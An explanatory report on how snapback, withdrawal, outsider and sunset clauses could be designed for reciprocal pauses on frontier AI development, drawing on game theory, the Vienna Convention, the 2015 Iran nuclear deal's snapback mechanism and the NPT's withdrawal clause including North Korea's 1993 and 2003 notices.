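# Snapback, withdrawal and sunset clauses for reciprocal AI pause agreements

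## What a conditional pause is and the ways it can end

A conditional (or reciprocal) pause is an agreement between companies or states to stop or cap the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. It binds each party only while the others also hold back. Some proposals would halt development outright, while others would set a training compute limit, which restricts how much computation anyone may use to train one AI model. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap slows progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms keep improving models trained with the same amount of computation. Either kind of agreement needs exit terms, which are the clauses that set out how it loosens, how it ends and how a party leaves.

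As of December 2026, no binding pause is in force among companies or states. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI called for slower development (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). President Trump and AI company leaders signed an accord later that month, but it is voluntary and provides for reviews of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). Washington and Beijing have begun limited contacts. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for AI incidents, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump,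 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. None of this limits what either country may train. Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, telling reporters in September, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

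### Why a party would pause only if its rival does

A developer that stops alone falls behind and removes little of the danger, since its rivals continue. Finke describes the present situation as a race among actors who want, or claim to want, to slow down but cannot because the others would overtake them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint is rational for a state only if it is confident enough that the other side is also constrained.

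An example with two developers, A and B, shows the structure. Every month, each developer either pauses or races. The table lists the month's value to A, then to B, in invented units.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both race, neither gains an advantage and both live with the danger, so each gets 1. If both pause, each gets 3. If A pauses while B races, B gets 4 and A gets 0, because A loses its position and still has to live with whatever B builds. The payoffs are reversed if B pauses while A races. In any single month A does better by racing, whatever B does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing.

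This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Martin uses that name for how the companies see their position. But it doesn't quite fit what their leaders have been asking for. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B had stopped. A developer that sincerely wants to pause once its rival does must value racing alone below a joint pause, say at 2 instead of 4. Game theorists call that an assurance game, and in it a joint pause holds as long as each side is sure the other will pause. But A can't see B's payoffs, and a rival that would rather race alone has every reason to make the same public statements as one that would be content with a joint pause.

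That doubt is why A reads the exit terms before it signs. Suppose the pause is to last twelve months, A keeps to it, and B cheats from the first day. A needs some number of months, *k*, to notice the breach, prove it and get free of its own obligations. It earns nothing in those months and 1 a month afterwards, which makes 12 − *k*. Without an agreement both would have raced and A would have had 12. With an honest B it would have had 36. If *p* is the chance that B is honest, signing is the better bet when

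36*p* + (12 − *k*)(1 − *p*) > 12, which simplifies to *p* > *k* / (24 + *k*).

If A can leave the pause within one month, it should sign if it thinks B is more than 4% likely to be honest. That threshold rises to 20% if leaving takes six months, and to 33% if A can't leave before the year ends. If B cheats from the first day and A takes *k* months to react, B earns 4 a month until then and 1 a month afterward, for a total of 12 + 3*k*. This is more than the 36 B would earn by pausing honestly only if *k* is more than eight months. A quick release therefore protects A and removes much of B's incentive to cheat, but it also makes the pause easier to abandon on a pretext.

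The example assumes, too optimistically, that A's losses stop when A starts work again. A also needs to know B's breakout time, which is how long a party that stops complying needs to reach the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. If B's breakout time is three months and A needs four to leave the agreement, B reaches that capability before A can resume work. The example also treats the parties as equals, which the United States and China are not. Finke takes American models to be around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A leader with that margin can withstand a few months of undetected cheating better than a follower can, so the two might well want different exit terms in the same treaty.

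### Four events and the clauses for them

Exit terms have to cover a proven breach, a party's change of mind, an outsider that catches up, a pause that has succeeded, and a pause that has reached its end date. The last two need separate clauses.

| Event | Clause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The others prove that a party has broken the limit | Snapback | Restores an earlier state of affairs, automatically or by a step that opponents cannot block |
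| A party no longer wants the agreement | Withdrawal clause | Lets that party leave, usually after giving notice and sometimes reasons |
| A state or company outside the agreement passes the limit or refuses to join | Outsider clause | Loosens the limit for the parties |
| The pause has served its purpose | Relaxation condition | Raises or removes the limit once the parties have met a stated condition |
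| The agreed time runs out | Sunset clause | Ends the agreement, or one of its limits, on a set date unless the parties renew it |

A party that withdraws properly breaks no promise, and the others get a warning. The length of the warning depends on the notice period, which is the time between announcing withdrawal and being free of the obligations. Suppose the notice period is four months and the leaver's breakout time is two. If the leaver complies until its notice runs out, the others have six months to prepare. If it cheats instead, they have two months if they catch the breach on its first day, and less if they catch it later.

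A holdout, meaning a state or company that is capable enough to matter but does not join, creates a different problem. For example, the United States and China might cap their training runs, and a third country might then buy enough chips for a run above the cap. Even if neither party had cheated or wanted to leave, the cap would no longer keep anyone safe. If their treaty had only a withdrawal clause, they would have to either keep a cap that a rival ignores or give up the whole agreement, including inspections. An outsider clause would let them raise the cap together and keep the rest of the agreement.

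For a pause that succeeds, Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the limit, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently. With a compute limit, the two differ only in degree, since a high enough cap amounts to no cap. Termination conditions have little precedent. Finke reviewed eight treaty regimes, from nuclear arms to the ozone layer, and found that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is achieved. They mostly regulate early withdrawal by individual states.

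A sunset clause avoids the argument about whether AI has become safe, because anyone can check a date. But a known end date gives each side a reason to cheat shortly before it. In the example with A and B, if A needs three months to react, B can comply for nine months and race for the last three, and the agreement will end before A can respond. B earns 39 this way, instead of the 36 it would earn by complying throughout. Finke sees a milder form of the same problem, in which developers who are confident that nobody will renew the limit can spend its final months preparing to scale up.

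### Two things that can snap back

People use "snapback" to mean two things. The first is that penalties on a violator return, as in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, where the penalties were United Nations sanctions. The second is that the limits end for all parties, so everyone is free to resume.

Suppose B secretly trains a model above the cap and inspectors prove it. If penalties snap back, B might lose access to imported chips, but A must still keep its training runs under the cap. If the freedom to resume snaps back, A and every other party may train above the cap the next day. A treaty could provide for either or both.

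### The default rules when a treaty has no exit terms

Negotiators sometimes omit exit terms or leave gaps in them. For treaties between states, the defaults come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. The convention does not cover pledges between companies.

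Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers the simplest cases, in which a state leaves in a way the treaty allows or all the parties agree to end the treaty, which they may do at any time. If the United States, China and Britain sign a pause with a three-month withdrawal clause, any one of them can leave by giving three months' notice, and all three can agree to end the pause immediately.

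Article 56 applies if a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it. A state may then withdraw only if it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. It must also give at least twelve months' notice. So if an AI pause treaty contained only a compute cap, a government that changed its mind would have to establish one of those grounds and then wait at least a year.

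Article 60 deals with material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Training far above the cap would surely count. In a pause between two states, the victim may then suspend the treaty or end it. With more parties it gets complicated:

- The other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone.
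- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others.

That last rule seems to fit an AI pause well. If one of ten states trains a model well beyond the cap, each of the other nine faces a rival it had agreed not to race. The rule comes close to letting all of them resume training, but it permits only suspension, and under Article 72 states must not obstruct the treaty's return in the meantime. It is hard to see how a state that trained a stronger model during the suspension could go back to where it was.

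Article 62 covers changed circumstances only under narrow conditions. The change must be fundamental, the parties must not have foreseen it, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Finke suggests that the most likely AI case is a non-signatory with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have. But anyone negotiating an AI pause will discuss holdouts at length, so a government could hardly claim later that the parties had not foreseen one. This is a strong reason to include a clause on non-signatories rather than rely on Article 62.

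The default rules are also slow. Under Article 65, a state that invokes a breach or changed circumstances must notify the other parties and wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If another party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, either can start conciliation. In the example with A and B, even if A detects a breach instantly, the three-month wait means it should want a better than 11% chance that B is honest. Under Article 45, a state that learns of a breach and carries on as if nothing had happened can also lose the right to invoke it.

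When a treaty ends, Article 70 frees the parties from further performance but preserves the legal position they built up under it. These defaults don't require a state that leaves lawfully to hand over the chips it bought while it was a member. Parties that want such a requirement, or a faster response to cheating, must write it into the treaty, and Article 60 allows any breach clause they agree on.

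## The Iran nuclear deal and its snapback mechanism

The best-known snapback clause is in the nuclear deal Iran made in July 2015 with six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. The negotiators wrote their own procedure rather than rely on default rules about breach. They set a deadline in days for every stage and arranged the final vote so that countries friendly to Iran could not block it. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in August 2025, and the UN sanctions on Iran returned a month later.

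### What Iran gave up, and breakout time

In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran agreed with the E3/EU+3 (six powers and the EU) to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% in weapons-grade material. Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67%, using up to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, and had to keep its stockpile of enriched uranium hexafluoride gas under 300 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored compliance.

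Breakout time is how long Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. Building the weapon would take longer. The deal's main text gives no breakout time, but its limits imply one. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that a bomb takes 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. The deal allowed Iran 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, including 7.4 kg of uranium-235. Even if Iran had extracted all of the uranium-235, it would have had less than a third of what one bomb needs, and the rest would have had to come from natural uranium.

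Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Turning a mass *F* of feed into a mass *P* of product and a mass *W* of waste takes

*P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*) units, where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)),

and *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each. Suppose Iran ran its stockpile down to the natural 0.7% and then enriched natural uranium, leaving 0.3% in the waste. One bomb's worth at 90% would take about 4,400 units. A first-generation centrifuge delivers roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them deliver about 4,550, and breakout time comes to nearly a year.

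The stockpile matters as much as the machines. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). That is enough for about ten bombs. Taking one bomb's worth from 60% to 90% needs fewer than 100 separative work units, which 5,060 old centrifuges could supply in about a week. (The sum leaves out the time to rearrange the machines.)

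### From complaint to sanctions in 65 days

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal set out what a participant can do if it thinks another is not keeping its commitments. The participant first complains to the Joint Commission, which includes all the participants.

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The Joint Commission tries to resolve the issue | 15 | 15 |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member Advisory Board, or both at once consider it | 15 | 30 |
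| The Joint Commission considers the board's non-binding opinion | 5 | 35 |
| The Security Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief | 30 | 65 |

The commission and the ministers can each extend their review, but only by consensus. A complainant that refuses any extension can therefore have sanctions restored 65 days after its first complaint. The Vienna Convention's default procedure normally takes at least three months.

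After the first 35 days, a complainant that still sees "significant non-performance" may stop performing its own commitments, in whole or in part, and may also notify the Security Council. The deal thus contains both kinds of snapback, because the first option frees the complainant from its obligations and the second brings back penalties on Iran.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, sets the rules for the last 30 days. Once a participant state has notified the Council of a complaint, members have ten days to propose a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If none does, the Council's president must propose one. The Council must vote within 30 days of the notification. Unless it adopts the resolution, the earlier sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The complainant can stop the process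 before then by telling the Council that the issue is resolved.

Snapback lets a single permanent member of the Security Council restore sanctions, because the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief. A Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no vote against it from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). If France had wanted new sanctions on Iran in the ordinary way, it would have needed a resolution to impose them, which Russia could have vetoed. Under snapback, France can veto the resolution to keep the relief, and the sanctions return. Russia can't prevent this with its own veto, because a veto can only block a resolution and the sanctions return when no resolution passes. The Council may still "decide otherwise", but that also takes a resolution, which France can veto.

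The design gives a great deal of power to a single state. A participant can act if it "believes" there is significant non-performance, without any finding that Iran is in breach, and the Advisory Board's opinion is not binding. Germany has slightly less power than the others because it can notify the Council but has no veto. It needs a permanent member to veto the resolution that would keep sanctions lifted, or enough members to withhold their support.

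Sanctions restored through snapback don't apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed before the sanctions returned, provided the work complied with the deal and the Council's resolutions. This protected firms that had relied on the deal, but it also gave Iran and its partners a reason to sign contracts early if they expected sanctions to return.

### The remedy expired before the limits

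The deal's limits were due to end on different dates. Some ran from Adoption Day (18 October 2015), when the commitments took effect, and others from Implementation Day (16 January 2016), when Iran had completed its first steps and the sanctions were lifted.

| Measure | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| UN arms embargo | 5 years | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on missile transfers | 8 years | October 2023 |
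| Snapback, with the rest of Resolution 2231 | 10 years | 18 October 2025 |
| Cap of 5,060 centrifuges | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Limits of 3.67% and 300 kg, and no enrichment at the Fordow site | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Surveillance of centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

If everyone had kept to the deal, the snapback would have expired five years before the enrichment limits did. During those years, any new UN sanctions would have needed an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. The early expiry was a concession to Iran. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, interviewed in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), explained that Tehran particularly wanted the Security Council to close its file so that others would treat Iran as a normal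 member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In one stage of the deal, the EU would end its remaining proliferation sanctions after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The text did not extend the eight years if the IAEA had not reached that conclusion by then.

### 2018: leaving a deal with no withdrawal clause

In May 2018 President Trump announced by memorandum that the United States would stop participating in the deal and would reimpose its own sanctions. No notice period applied, because the deal's main text has no withdrawal clause and the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months' notice covers only treaties. The participants had described the steps they would take as "voluntary measures", and the US government treated the deal as a political commitment.

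The United States could have triggered snapback by claiming that Iran was in breach. *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States instead restored its own sanctions in stages over several months. A breach claim would have been hard to support, since Iran was complying at the time. But the US sanctions alone eliminated most of Iran's gains from the deal. Davenport told Just Security that they ended nearly all the business with Iran that the deal allowed.

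Iran had no comparable way to punish the United States, since snapback restored sanctions on Iran. It could, however, stop meeting its own commitments, and in 2015 it had stated that it would treat renewed US sanctions as grounds for doing so "in whole or in part". It chose to do so partially and gradually. The IAEA first verified activities above the deal's limits in July 2019, fourteen months after the US withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Iran exceeded more limits over time, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

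Iran said it was responding to the loss of the deal's benefits, which the remaining participants had failed to make up for. The timing is consistent with this, since Iran complied before the US left and for about a year afterward. But Iran had been improving its enrichment before 2015 despite UN sanctions, so it might have broken some limits even if the US had stayed.

Both sides also tried the lower stages of the dispute procedure. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began it on 14 January 2020 (Hickey, *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, 2020). On 23 January, nine days into the fifteen-day period, the participants extended the discussion, and on 4 February they extended it indefinitely (Iran Watch, *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*). Iran brought its own complaint against the three European countries on 3 July 2020 (Crowell & Moring, *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution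 Mechanism Under JCPOA*, 2020). The 65-day timetable depends on the complainant refusing extensions, which the Europeans did not do in 2020.

### 2020: a state that had left tries to use snapback

The United States reversed its position on snapback in August 2020. The Trump administration wanted to keep the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to expire that October, so it notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance.

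The United States had the right to trigger snapback only if it was still a participant in the nuclear deal (the JCPOA). Resolution 2231 lets a "JCPOA participant State" start the process by notifying the Security Council, and paragraph 10 lists the United States as a participant. The United States argued that this definition still applied because no provision removed a state that stopped taking part. The other powers answered that a state that had announced the end of its participation could not be a participant. The Americans had a reasonable case based on the text alone. But their reading would let a state abandon its side of the deal and still punish the other party for not keeping to it, which is an odd result for a reciprocal agreement.

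No court decided the question. The Council's president held that the United States could not proceed, and the remaining powers agreed. When the 30 days ended on 19 September 2020, the United States announced that the UN sanctions were back in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote the same day that the uncertainty prevented him from acting. The United States maintained that the sanctions were in force, despite disagreement from most of the Council, until the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

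A sentence in the resolution saying whether a state that had left the deal could still trigger snapback would have prevented the argument. Snapback was also not fully automatic. Opponents couldn't block it by winning a vote, but it still depended on others accepting that it had been validly triggered. In 2020 officials and governments didn't accept this, and the arms embargo expired on schedule.

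### 2025: the Europeans trigger it

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to delay snapback's October expiry by six months if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its inspection obligations and addressed concerns about its highly enriched uranium. A meeting in Geneva on 25 August produced no agreement. Three days later the three European countries notified the Security Council, as Davenport (2025) recounts in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. They listed breaches going back to 2019, including excess enriched uranium, heavy water and centrifuges, as well as restrictions on inspectors.

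Talks continued during the 30 days. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an arrangement in Cairo to restart cooperation, but the Europeans found it inadequate because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites. Iran's foreign minister later claimed that Iran and France had made progress on a compromise but that France couldn't get American approval for it. The Europeans said that Iran had not engaged seriously.

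The Council voted on continued relief on 19 September. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Nine votes were needed, so the measure would have failed even without a French or British veto. A week later, a proposal by China and Russia to extend the October deadline to 18 April 2026 also failed. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, which was 8 p.m. in New York, so some accounts date the return to 27 September and others to 28 September.

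#### How much the October deadline mattered

Snapback would have expired on 18 October. The Europeans had to notify the Council by about 17 September for the 30 days to finish before then, so they acted with about three weeks to spare. To run the full 65-day procedure again, they would have had to begin by mid-August.

The extension offer suggests that the Europeans triggered snapback when they did because they would otherwise have lost the option. They were willing to wait another six months, on conditions, if they would still have snapback at the end. Iran's breaches alone don't explain the timing, since Iran had been over the limits for six years. Davenport told Just Security that Russia and China had not condemned the violations, so after October the Council was unlikely to apply new pressure unless Iran openly moved toward a weapon.

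That summer, inspectors had also just lost track of the enriched uranium, and since February American diplomats had been under presidential orders to work with allies to complete snapback. Either pressure might have led the Europeans to act even without an expiry date. Most plausibly, they acted because of Iran's conduct, and the deadline determined when. The American attempt in 2020 looks similar, since it also came in August, two months before a scheduled expiry. Two cases are limited evidence, but in both, the approaching expiry did more than the latest breach to determine when a state used or tried to use the penalty.

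### What happened afterward

China, Russia and Iran refused to recognise the result. In a letter of 18 October 2025, the day Resolution 2231 was originally due to expire, they argued that it had expired and the Iranian file was closed. They said the European notification was void because the three governments that sent it had "ceased to perform" their own commitments, and so had no standing, and because they had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. The argument about standing closely resembles the case against the United States in 2020.

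The second objection depends on which text governs. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, the complainant is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" participants to use the procedure and then lets any participant state notify the Council. The Europeans could also point to the procedure they had begun in 2020, although the participants had extended it without an end date. Their position seems stronger under the resolution's wording, but, as in 2020, no court has ruled on it.

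#### Inspections and the war

Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes, two months before the European notification, so snapback did not end inspections. After snapback, Iran announced that it would also suspend the Cairo arrangement. The return of sanctions therefore probably removed one way to resume inspections. It is unclear how much access the arrangement would have given, because Iran and the IAEA described it differently. Iran had also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though its president said in September that it would stay.

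A new war began on 28 February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned, but there is little evidence that snapback caused it. Davenport had warned that snapback could lead Iran and the United States back toward conflict. Yet Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran in June 2025, when the UN sanctions were still lifted, so they evidently didn't need snapback as a reason to attack.

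In June 2026, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi expected inspectors to gain access to Iran's enrichment sites under an interim memorandum that Iran and the United States had signed (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). At a Security Council meeting in October, he was still urging Iran to grant immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency had not visited key nuclear facilities since June 2025. The agency cannot verify where the enriched uranium is or how much remains.

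#### How far states apply the sanctions

The restored UN measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise missile development. They also require Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, which is stricter than the 2015 deal. The EU reinstated the UN sanctions and its own nuclear-related ones on 29 September 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*. In June 2026 France, Britain, three other European countries, the United States, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates called on every UN member to apply the sanctions fully, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026).

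Russia and China treat the measures as void and have kept the UN from monitoring them. Snapback revived a Council committee to oversee the sanctions and authorised a panel of experts to investigate violations. Guterres proposed members for the panel, but the Council never approved them. Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that by September 2026 Russian and Chinese objections had effectively stopped the committee's work too. The IAEA's board had voted the day before to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance.

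On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it. The sanctions had returned the previous September because a resolution failed, a design the drafters of 2015 chose so that no veto could block their return. The drafters did not extend this protection to monitoring and enforcement, so renewing the panel's mandate still required a resolution that could be vetoed.

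The United States has since looked for a way around the Security Council. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) describes a plan for a separate monitoring body. AP mentions one model, the group of states that took over monitoring of North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel there in 2024. Such a group could publish evidence of violations but couldn't make China or Russia act on it.

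The UN sanctions were always going to have little economic effect, because American sanctions had already cut Iran off from most trade in 2018. When the UN measures returned, China was buying about 90% of Iran's oil exports, at a discount (Takeyh, 2025, *The Ripple Effect of UN Sanctions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*).

### Two judgements of the mechanism

The case for snapback is that it did what its drafters wanted. Three states restored six sanctions resolutions in 30 days against the opposition of two permanent members, which no other Security Council procedure would have allowed. They also removed the October end date, so the Iranian nuclear issue now stays before the Council indefinitely. Takeyh views the outcome favourably, calling it a profound setback for Iran and valuing the return of zero enrichment as a principle of international law. Takeyh also thinks fear of snapback was part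 of the reason Iran kept negotiating with the IAEA after the June strikes, so the threat had some effect before it was carried out.

The case against snapback starts from the six years in which nobody used it successfully. The Security Council procedure restores all the old sanctions or none of them, and Iran had said in advance that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. While Iran still kept some of its commitments, a European government that triggered snapback risked losing those too. Snapback could also be used only once, and it works poorly against a party that breaks its limits gradually, because no single breach looks serious enough to justify the whole penalty.

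This criticism needs qualification. The deal did allow smaller responses, because a complainant could stop performing "in part", for example by restoring a few national sanctions. The Europeans also had a reason to hold back regardless of how the penalty was designed, since the United States had left first and they were trying to save what remained of the deal. A graded UN penalty might have gone unused for the same reason, but it would at least have given them an option between ending the deal and holding an open-ended discussion, which is where their complaint of January 2020 ended up.

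Whichever view one takes, snapback could restore only the legal position. In 2016 the procedure took 65 days and Iran's breakout time was nearly a year, so the powers could have complained, restored sanctions and still had months to put pressure on Iran before it had enough material for a bomb. By the summer of 2025 Iran had done most of the enrichment work for about ten bombs. The strikes had damaged its enrichment plants, but a Security Council vote could not dilute its uranium from 60% enrichment to 3.67% or help inspectors find it.

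## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause

The 2015 deal supplemented the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in March 1970 and still binds Iran. The NPT lets the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China keep nuclear weapons because each had exploded one before 1967. In exchange, they must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets IAEA inspectors check its nuclear material, and in return has a right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

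The withdrawal clause is Article X. Several other arms treaties have nearly the same one, and a draft treaty on superintelligence copies its wording.

### What a state must do to leave

The first paragraph of Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The treaty doesn't define these terms. The party must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must include a statement of the events.

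The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". A neighbour's first nuclear test would surely qualify, while a trade dispute would not. Iranian politicians have given reasons of both kinds for withdrawing. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) quotes Ebrahim Rezaei, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security commission, calling withdrawal the "best response" to American economic pressure. Under the treaty's wording, economic pressure is a weak ground for withdrawal, and the American and Israeli bombing of nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting is a far stronger one.

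"Supreme interests" suggests a danger to the state's security or survival, which is a high bar, but the words "if it decides" leave the departing state to judge whether it has met that bar. Other members can say that its reasons are inadequate, and the Security Council can impose sanctions if it finds a threat to peace, as it can against any state. Article X gives neither the power to refuse the withdrawal.

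The three-month notice period is a quarter of the twelve months that the Vienna Convention sets as a default for treaties with no withdrawal clause. Notice must also go to the recipients named in Article X. According to Eghtesad Online (2025), one Iranian draft law would have required the government to notify the IAEA's Board of Governors. A letter to the board alone would not start the three months, because Article X does not mention the board.

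The NPT's negotiators took most of the withdrawal clause's wording from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Soviet negotiators thought the 1963 treaty needed no such clause, since a sovereign state could always leave. The Americans wanted one, largely as protection against China, which was close to its first test and was not going to sign. The NPT's drafters added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to give reasons for withdrawing.

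### From 25 years to no end date

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union proposed that the NPT should last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and some other non-nuclear states objected to renouncing nuclear weapons for ever while the nuclear powers promised only to negotiate. The compromise, set out in the second paragraph of Article X, was to hold a conference twenty-five years after the treaty took effect. The conference would decide by majority whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods".

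This was weaker than an ordinary sunset clause, because the parties could not choose to let the treaty lapse in 1995. But a single fixed extension would have set an end date, and a series of extensions would have let the non-nuclear states ask each time how much the nuclear powers had disarmed.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. Canada gathered more than 100 co-sponsors for an indefinite extension, so a majority of the 178 parties already supported it. On 11 May the parties agreed to the extension "without a vote", as the fact sheet *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) records. States that had doubts got other decisions in return, including a stronger review process, a promise to conclude a comprehensive test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

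Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995, members disappointed by this can no longer withhold renewal and can only complain or withdraw. If an AI pause agreement copied the treaty's extension clause, a majority could make the pause permanent for everyone, including parties that had joined because it was temporary. A party that objected would then have to rely on the ordinary withdrawal clause.

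### North Korea: a notice stopped with a day to run

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring an inspection agreement into force until April 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's chemical analysis suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, and so might have had more than it declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites that might have held evidence of this.

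On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. It cited joint American and South Korean military exercises, which it described as a nuclear threat, and the IAEA's alleged bias. The three depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

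The withdrawal would have taken effect on 12 June 1993. On 11 June, after talks with the United States in New York, North Korea said it was suspending the withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". The notice period gave the other side time to find out what North Korea wanted and to negotiate. The episode also showed North Korea what it could gain by threatening to leave. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and said it would remain in the NPT. The United States promised to arrange two power reactors and annual deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil.

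That arrangement collapsed in late 2002. American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, the oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension of its withdrawal. It claimed that all but one day of the 1993 notice period had already passed and that it would therefore be out of the treaty the next day.

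Article X has no provision for pausing a notice, and lawyers have drawn different conclusions from the gap.

| View | Reasoning | Date North Korea left |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's | The 1993 notice had only stopped, with one day left | 11 January 2003 |
| A new notice was needed | The suspension cancelled the 1993 notice, so the three months began again | 10 April 2003 |
| The withdrawal was invalid | The notice or the reasons did not meet Article X | It never left |

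The Vienna Convention gives some support to the second view, because it lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before the notice takes effect and has no category for a suspended notice. North Korea's version would also defeat the purpose of the notice period, because a state could serve almost all of its notice once, suspend it, and then keep the ability to leave overnight indefinitely. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) takes the strict position that North Korea "illegally withdrew without proper notice". That seems right about 11 January. Three months have long since passed on any count, however, so it is less convincing about the years since, unless one also rejects North Korea's reasons for withdrawing.

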